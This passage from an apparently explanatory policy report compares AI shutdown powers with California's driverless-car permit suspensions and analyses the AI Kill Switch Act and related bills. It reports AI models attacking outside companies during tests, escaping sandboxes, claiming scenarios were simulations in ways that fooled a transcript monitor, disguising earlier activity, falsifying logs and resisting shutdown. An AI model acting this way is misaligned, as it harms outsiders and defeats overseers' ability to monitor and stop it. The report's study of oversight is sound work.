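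Comparing several models in the same test helps to separate the two explanations, because if the test alone caused the misbehavior, all the models should misbehave about equally often. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. It had connected them to the internet on purpose, so Anthropic's configuration mistake was not a factor. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their combined 44 runs.

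These runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused things that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, which made the task seem impossible within the rules. But Anthropic found a similar gap between models when it recreated the problem in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The models also treated the scenario as fake whenever they did serious harm, and in the simulation they were right.

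Both the test and the model contributed, and Mythos 5 did much worse than most of its peers. These results don't show what Mythos 5 "really" believed, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. But anyone deciding whether to keep a model running doesn't need to settle that question, because a model that convinces itself its victims are fictional can do as much damage as one that recognizes they are real.

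The same ambiguity can mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, using an AI that reads transcripts after the fact, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Anthropic says a newer monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably catches this behaviour.

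### What the companies and the authorities did

Most of the response went into fixing the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes new rules for outside testers, who should keep tests off the internet by default, check before each test that it is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and tell the model what it must not touch. By then, internal and external cybersecurity tests had resumed. AISI similarly planned tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better-designed tasks.

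Anthropic also addressed the models' behaviour, mainly by changing how it trains later models. It paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of that training was still paused at the end of August. It added tests for this kind of misbehaviour and expanded the training meant to teach models when to stop. There is no sign that it retrained Mythos 5 itself.

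Partners still had access to Mythos 5 on 31 August, when Anthropic was still writing rules for them. Keeping Fable 5, the public version, on sale is fairly easy to defend, because Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Partners use Mythos 5 without those cybersecurity safeguards, so the same defence doesn't apply to it.

Anthropic also argues that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its own experiments give some reason to doubt this. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried in 70%, so a rule strict enough to require withdrawing Mythos 5 over this result would also have required withdrawing Sonnet 4.6.

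No authority appears to have asked for any of these models to be withdrawn. The clearest official demand was a letter from Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 7 August. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published her questions, which included when Meta had detected the break-in, whether it had told any federal agency, and who could approve tests with reduced safeguards. She asked for written answers within a month and called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure, but did not ask Meta to stop using Muse Spark.

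The US government took no action comparable to the June order when Mythos 5 turned out to have entered a real company's database. As in OpenAI's case, the developer had already stopped the tests, so there was no refusal to anger officials.

### Why the models stayed in use

The innocent explanation probably mattered most at the start, when Anthropic, Meta and Google could all point to a configuration mistake by the same contractor. A company that thinks its test was broken will naturally repair the test. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic left Mythos 5 with its partners after it dropped that reading. By 31 August it was describing two alignment failures. It may have thought that the new monitoring and newer models had dealt with most of the danger, but this is a guess.

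Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, which supports its view that the models were only pursuing their tasks. In AISI's case, however, when somebody publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. AISI says the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Mythos 5 showed the most deceptive behaviour in any of these cases, and this did not lead to a withdrawal either, so the absence of concealment can't fully explain why models were not withdrawn.

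There is better evidence that the limited harm mattered. Google gave it as a reason for staying silent, and AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. Anthropic's incidents did cause modest harm. Opus 4.7 downloaded personal data and deleted a user's account, and Anthropic calls the incidents serious.

Google's other reason, that Gemini stopped by itself, is weaker than it sounds. An internal Anthropic model also stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic found encouraging in July. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Gemini stopped in all three cases, by Google's account, which is harder to attribute to chance. Outsiders could not debate this while Google kept the incidents private.

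Companies may also have wanted to avoid the cost of withdrawing a model, but no public evidence shows that this decided any of these cases. The closest evidence concerns a decision Anthropic made before anyone knew about the break-ins. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it after tests showed only a small difference in alignment. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake, which makes the decision a misjudged trade-off between safety and usefulness.

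People may also be getting used to such incidents. Willison, the software developer who reconstructed OpenAI's timeline, started a blog tag for accidental cyberattacks by AI companies, and the tag had 20 posts by 10 October. He greeted Anthropic's disclosure with "It happened again!" and Meta's with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". After Google's incident, he joked that Gemini had finally caught up on "Felony Bench". One October post under the tag quotes a report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

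One blogger's jokes are weak evidence of how executives and officials make decisions, and he also used the posts to argue for closer monitoring. The timing doesn't fit habituation well either. OpenAI's case was already public when Anthropic and AISI quickly stopped their tests, and Google chose silence in late July, when such incidents were still new. Repetition can also alarm people. Paganini (2026), in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, took the third company's disclosure to mean that such incidents were no longer isolated.

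Whether or not people have stopped caring about these incidents, their repetition lets each company excuse itself by saying that its rivals have the same problem, as OpenAI did when California sued it.

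## Driverless cars, where the regulator already holds a permit

Driverless cars are AI systems too, and a company needs a state permit to run them on California's public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has twice used these permits to stop driverless cars within about three weeks of a dangerous incident. The DMV didn't need a new law, or an existing law meant for something else, like the export rules the US government used against Anthropic.

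### Cruise and the missing footage

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco. She fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and travelled about 20 feet before stopping again.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise told the press that it had shared the material proactively and swiftly. The DMV's account of the meeting is more detailed, but it comes from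 one of the parties involved.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, having decided that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit. Cruise could request a hearing, but this would not delay the suspension. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver in the car.

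The suspension came 22 days after the crash but only 11 days after the DMV received the full video, so the missing footage may account for up to half of the delay. The permit let officials act quickly on what they knew, but they depended on the company for much of that information. California can also suspend a permit for misrepresentation, which gives companies a reason to disclose faults. This partly answers the Atlantic Council's worry that companies will stop sharing what they find if disclosure can lead to enforcement.

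A permit system can also let a service grow too fast. California splits authority over driverless cars between the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says that San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements before it authorised an expansion. Before the suspension, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a crash with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs.

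Cruise responded to the suspension by halting its driverless cars across the United States, although California had no power over its cars in other states. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension probably wasn't the only cause, but it had taken Cruise off the streets of its home city while Waymo, its main rival, kept growing. According to a later California State Assembly paper, Waymo was the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state.

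### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By the following spring, its cars were driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, lists six such events in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day, updated its software in June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. Public rides returned in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

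The fix did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's cars had three more closed-lane incidents on 9 November.

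On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The agency found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The recent freeway incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

The ban came six days after the incident near Burlingame, which was slower than the federal government's response to Amazon's warning about Fable 5 but far faster than California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The regulator also seems to have made a difference. In May, Waymo halted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents, but in November its cars were still getting into closed lanes four days after Burlingame.

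The ban was narrow and left Waymo's cars running on city streets. The company says it gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets nationwide. According to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

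To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. Waymo therefore has to justify ending the ban, whereas under the Atlantic Council's proposal for AI models, officials would have to justify continuing a suspension.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo owns the cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software itself. One recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had fixed by 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for that yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

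Federal regulators are also asking whether an earlier recall worked. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed that fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). OpenAI's repair before the Hugging Face attack failed in much the same way. The freeway ban keeps Waymo's cars out of freeway construction zones even if no one has found the right fix.

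### The case against a wider stop

Waymo can argue that stopping its cars would make the roads more dangerous. It says that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

Independent research broadly supports this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. After excluding incidents too minor for most people to report to the police, the researchers found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer crashes causing injury. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

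Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the average ride is four miles (an invented figure), half a million rides a week add up to two million miles. If the state took every Waymo off the road and human drivers covered those miles, there would be between five and six more crashes a week (2 × 2.78). Regulators who worry only about crashes they might be blamed for could easily overlook these extra crashes.

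Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, warned in July against overreacting to "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. His warning does not apply well to the November ban, because the DMV was responding to repeated incidents and let most of the service continue.

The safety figures also provide little evidence about freeway construction zones. The IIHS data ends in 2024, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, and Waymo's own figures average over all kinds of road. A car that speeds past workers without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash in either set. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from past driving may be a poor guide to how today's cars perform. The figures are good support for the DMV's decision to let Waymo drive in cities, but they are weak evidence for letting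 it back on freeways.

### Applying the same conditions to AI models

The DMV could act quickly because it had issued a permit that it could suspend or restrict, knew who ran the cars, and could find the cars on public roads. Officials could also see the danger, at least once they had the full footage, and Waymo could stop one service without stopping the others. A general-purpose model that runs in many data centres meets few of these conditions today, though legislators could partly create each of them.

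| Condition | What a law could create for AI models | What no law could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A permit that officials can suspend | A permit to offer or test a frontier model | That a developer abroad would obey |
| A known operator | A register of the companies that serve each model | Knowing who runs a stolen or downloaded copy |
| Machines in known places | A register of large data centres | Finding every smaller site that could run a copy |
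| Visible danger | A duty to keep logs and report incidents | Noticing a danger that leaves no obvious sign |
| A stop limited to one service | Separate switches for products, tools and customers | A clear line between harmful and harmless requests |

The permit is the easiest of these to create. The informal licensing that followed the Fable 5 order shows that officials want something like it, and members of Congress have proposed statutes. It would have to cover testing as well as release, because a permit for commercial models alone wouldn't have applied to the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. California's freeway ban also covers Waymo's driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

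It would be harder to decide what a model must do to earn a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, and the company must also make a structured case that the vehicles are safe. This is manageable because the cars only have to drive. Nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do, and Fable 5 had passed through government testing before Amazon found its jailbreak. A permit for AI models might therefore be more useful for stopping them after release than for keeping dangerous ones off the market.

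Officials don't need to know where the servers are if the developer still controls its model and obeys the order. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in less than five hours, without anyone visiting a data centre. Location matters when a developer refuses or has lost control. Police can impound a robotaxi because it has to be on a public road to carry passengers, whereas a model can attack a company from a building officials don't know about. The two cases are weak evidence that force would work even for cars, since both companies complied.

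Passengers and police can often see when a driverless car is dangerous, which is harder to reproduce with AI models. SFist (2026) reported that a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May posted that "police chased us". In November, highway patrol officers saw the danger themselves. By contrast, the first two companies that Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins had not noticed them. Companies testing driverless cars in California have had to report crashes since 2014, and a similar duty for AI developers would at least have made it harder for Google to keep its incidents private. But by the DMV's account, Cruise left out the worst part of its crash when it met officials the next day. The DMV found out because another agency knew. With an AI model, the developer's logs may be the only record, and some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their logs.

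Stopping only one service is less disruptive, so it is easier for officials to order and for a company to accept. With cars, an engineer can draw the limit on a map, and anyone can see whether a car has crossed it. Cybersecurity has no comparable boundary, because defenders and attackers may ask a model to find the same flaw. The Fable 5 order was meant to separate American from foreign users, but both lost access.

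Under the DMV's new rules, local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. A similarly clear rule for AI agents could require a developer to cut their internet access during an incident while leaving ordinary chat running. This might have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if OpenAI had known about every route they were using. It would have done little about Fable 5, because people could still have misused the model's answers.

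## American bills and orders for a power to shut down AI

California's DMV could order Waymo off the freeways because state law had already given it power over driverless cars. No American agency has a similar power over AI models, though several politicians want to create that power. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order the company behind a powerful AI system to restrict it or switch it off.

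### Which companies and models the Act covers

The Act applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

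The revenue test could leave out new models, which are the ones most likely to surprise people. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from the model in 2025. If DHS had to apply the test to each model separately, Fable 5 could not have come under the Act before January 2027. Counting a company's revenue from all its large models together would make more sense. DHS might be able to make this change, because the Act requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

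It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company keeps for its own staff, like the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the Act as covering only systems offered to others. But the definition of a covered system depends only on computing cost, so DHS could argue that once a company qualifies through its products, the Act also covers its unreleased models.

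DHS would have 90 days to write a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. DHS's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the rule.

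A company that runs a model on its own servers can probably do all four already, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests. The Act also requires a company to have a switch but not to use it, so a developer that saw its model misbehaving could lawfully leave it running until DHS ordered otherwise.

### What counts as an incident

DHS could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

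- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

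In the Act's four examples of a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, subverts its monitoring, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

This definition is much broader than the two described at the start, because it covers lapses that are neither potentially catastrophic nor hard to reverse. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Such a broad definition would let DHS act before anyone was hurt, which the Atlantic Council's proposal would not allow. But companies might have to report so many minor incidents that officials would miss the serious ones.

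However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress had to pass the bill this year because models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks" of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by then all began in tests, so the bill might not apply to any of them.

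The timing may explain this gap. The draft on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. DHS could argue that a test is no longer a controlled environment once agents reach someone else's servers. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on the test, and that the Act doesn't define "other structured testing".

The Act would probably not have applied to Fable 5 either, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak through testing and the model did what they asked. Even if criminals had used the same jailbreak, DHS might have had to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage before the Act let it intervene. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's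 models.

### A Friday night under the Act

Suppose the Act is in force and a large American developer sells an agent that manages stock and orders for thousands of businesses. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer notices that some copies have rewritten their permissions to keep running after their tasks end. Nobody has been hurt. The model is in ordinary commercial use and has changed its own restrictions, so this looks like a loss-of-control scenario.

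The company would have 15 days from when it "becomes aware" of the incident to tell DHS. The Act does not specify whether the company becomes aware when the engineer does or only when an executive does. This could affect the deadline, since OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July what their on-call staff had seen in June. The company would not have to tell its customers anything unless DHS issued an order.

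If someone reported a dangerous AI to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to shut it down, acting through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before acting, but would not need their agreement. This could delay a shutdown by hours if one of the three officials can't be reached. The Act sets no deadline or standard of proof for the decision.

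DHS could subpoena documents, but that first night it would probably have to rely on what the developer chose to share, as the European officials did in the FlowGPT exercise. The Act does not require DHS to have its own experts on call.

If DHS orders the developer to stop the model for everyone, the developer must save the weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm to DHS "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order. DHS must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or another technical review, which is a strength of the Act. But the order binds only the developer, so a copy running on a stranger's server would keep running even if the developer complied fully.

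The developer has until noon on Monday to ask DHS to reconsider. If DHS doesn't reply within five days, the request fails. The model stays off in the meantime. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The order has no expiry date, and the Act includes no test for lifting it. The developer might not know what would satisfy DHS, whereas California told Waymo what it must show to return to the freeways. DHS must report the incident to Congress, again with no deadline.

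If the developer ignored the order, DHS could fine it up to $20 million a day after a hearing. For other violations, such as a late report, the maximum is $2 million a day. The $20 million maximum adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a developer that earns more than that from the model could afford to keep running it for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a judge to enforce the order, and defying a judge is much riskier. The Act has no criminal penalties, whereas the export-control letter to Anthropic threatened prosecution.

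### Rival proposals and the question of who is responsible

No American agency currently has the specific job of stopping a rogue AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that AI is still subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes. The Commerce Department controls exports and tests models, CISA helps protect infrastructure, and the FBI investigates computer crime. Each might be able to help in an emergency, but officials would first have to work out which agency was in charge.

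The Kill Switch Act would let DHS order a shutdown. Moran, who co-sponsored it, has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would send reports to Commerce. Developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. If both bills became law, Commerce could learn of a danger eight days before DHS.

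Moran's reporting rule would still improve on the one in the Kill Switch Act. OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents scanning the company's research network on 27 June. Moran's seven-day deadline would have expired on 4 July, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, leaving aside the exemption for tests, would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. But the staff did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it under either rule. Moran's bill also does not give anyone the power to stop a model.

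Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to manage risks, undergo audits and report incidents. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in these areas. That could leave a state free to create a shutdown power but unable to require the reports and audits it would rely on to decide when to use that power. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed.

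California has gone furthest among the states. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked experts to consider a kill switch and independent audits but did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released two months later, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

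California's plan also calls for independent testing during training and development as well as after release. If the shutdown power had the same scope, it would cover dangerous research models and tests, which the Kill Switch Act may leave out. But the recommendations do not give officials any new power. The legislature would presumably have to pass a law to do that, and Newsom leaves office in January.

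| Measure | What it would let officials do | Who would act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Restrict or shut down a system after an incident | DHS | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Receive reports of dangers within seven days | Commerce Department | Introduced, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Require risk management, audits and incident reports | Federal government | Introduced, with its limits on state laws still in dispute |
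| Newsom's executive order | Study a shutdown power | Expert panel | In force, with recommendations published on 18 November |
| California's recommendations | Order an emergency shutdown and limit AI self-improvement | State government | Not law |

### Objections to a shutdown power

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier wrote in *Lawfare* in October that it was "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers the first question fairly well by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security.

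The Act is weaker on the other two points. It does not define "shut down", which could mean withdrawing one product, stopping every version of a model, or also stopping the copies the developer's own staff use. An order would have to be "proportionate" to the incident, but an incident can be anything from a deleted test to a disaster. DHS could clarify this by publishing examples in advance, which would also save time during an incident.

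Others worry that attackers could use the switch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes the switch itself as the danger. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, argues that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with spare keys that would have let officials listen in.

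The comparison seems only partly fair. The government would have held the Clipper keys, whereas under the Act the company would keep the switch and DHS would tell the company when to use it. Companies that host their own models can already turn them off, so a hacker who wanted to shut down a popular model already has controls to attack. The objection would be much stronger if DHS required a remote signal that could stop every company's models at once, or a switch inside software that customers run themselves. The Act requires neither, but it leaves much of the design to DHS.

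The AI might also resist shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says models can do this by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that they have already been caught trying all three. The Act treats sabotage and concealment as grounds for an order, but an order can't restore a disabled switch. In the disaster the Examiner imagines, the AI has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its operators. DHS could then fine the company every day, but the fines wouldn't stop the AI.

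Many people distrust whoever would order a shutdown. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide. Charles (2026), writing from the right in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". The June order against Anthropic makes this fear reasonable, because it came after the company had quarrelled with the administration for months.

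The Act includes some protections, such as the report to Congress and the right to go to court. But the first appeal goes to the department that gave the order, and the definition of loss of control is so broad that DHS could find an incident at almost any large developer. Under the Act, freedom-of-information laws would also not cover the non-public information that companies submit, so outsiders would find it harder to check whether an incident was serious.

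Supporters can reply that the government already has something like a kill switch. Small Wars Journal, summarising Rozenshtein's argument, describes enormous federal power over frontier AI with no coherent legal framework for using it. A statute that named the decision-maker and allowed appeals would be better than an improvised export order. But the Act would leave the export power in place, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could use whichever law had fewer checks. Congress could address much of this problem by making shutdown orders lapse after a few weeks unless DHS published evidence for renewing them, and by barring officials from using export rules for the same purpose.

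Finally, a shutdown could harm the model's customers. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions, for instance, could lose it because of something the model did at a warehouse. DHS would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote its general rule, but for a particular order, the Act requires only that the action be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It does not require DHS to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself, though a sensible Secretary presumably would.

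Moving customers to an earlier version would often reduce the damage. In June, for example, many Fable 5 users could fall back on Opus 4.8. This would not help if the older model had the same fault, or if a hospital had never tested its systems with that model. TechTarget advises firms to consider shutdowns in their contracts with AI suppliers before any law requires it. Hospitals could also practise working without the model, as they do for power cuts. These preparations would also be useful in an ordinary outage.

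Mark Beall leads the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill. He argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects customers to trust developers more if the developers can stop their agents. This is plausible for narrow switches that developers control themselves, but a hospital might trust a product less if a government could turn it off everywhere without notice.

### Why public worry has not produced a law

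A Politico poll from September 2026 found that six in 10 American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half said development should be paused. Klaassen and Frazier cite the poll as a sign of public concern after the summer's rogue AI incidents. Support for a kill switch seems even higher. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says polling by the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters, including majorities in both parties, want developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut down their systems.

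These figures are less useful to a legislator than they look. "At least a moderate risk" includes both people who are terrified and people who are somewhat uneasy, and neither figure measures how many would change their vote over AI. People who agree that a switch should exist may also disagree about who should control it. A Democrat who distrusts Trump and a Republican who distrusts regulators could both be among the 86% and still oppose giving the switch to DHS.

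People who want a pause may not be satisfied with the Kill Switch Act, since it would let development continue until something went wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a separate bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. People who worry about AI are therefore divided among several remedies, and legislators can support one of them without helping any to pass.

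The dispute over state laws has made agreement in Congress harder. Lieu wants states to be able to exceed federal standards, and would reject a bill that stopped them. Developers would presumably prefer one set of rules to 50. The White House proposed a blueprint for federal AI legislation in March, but The Center Square reported in August that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber. A shutdown power could pass on its own, without settling the whole dispute, and this is roughly what Lieu has been trying to do.

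Lieu said in November that Congress could pass the bill in its "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If it doesn't, the bill will expire and someone will have to reintroduce it. Its chances in the House may then be better, because Democrats will control the chamber and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu expects more hearings and votes on AI, and plans to publish a separate bill on testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

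Any bill would still need to pass the Senate and get President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. Trump might like a law that gave his administration more power over AI companies. But his June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, and his officials have already shown they can get a model withdrawn without a new law.

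## Britain's refusal of a shutdown power and the European Union's existing powers

The US government could get Fable 5 withdrawn because Anthropic is an American company. Most other governments depend on the same few developers but have much less power over them. In September 2026, the British government cited this problem when it rejected a proposed power to shut down dangerous AI. The European Union already has a law that lets it order models off its market, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet.

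### The proposal in Parliament

In June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) with the support of 11 other MPs, including two Conservatives. The bill updates Britain's rules for protecting essential services such as energy and water. The amendment would have let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one.

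The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale, so ministers could have acted before anyone died.

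Much of the amendment would have required data-centre operators to prepare for a shutdown order by installing the equipment needed to obey it, keeping a secure channel to the government and holding regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have had to report what went wrong and fix it before restarting, whereas the American AI Kill Switch Act has no test for lifting an order. The Secretary of State would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled it or awarded compensation.

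However, the amendment covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so the power would probably not have applied to it even if it had been running in London.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. Antipov (2026), in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*, reports that failing to prepare for a shutdown could have brought up to two years in prison. Peers debated the amendment on 1 September but did not vote. The government's spokesperson replied that the bill would already let the authorities order a regulated organisation to stop using a dangerous model and isolate it. The government thought closing whole sites was too blunt, because AI systems are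 often spread across several data centres and countries, and a closure would cut off unrelated services.

### The government's reason, and when it holds

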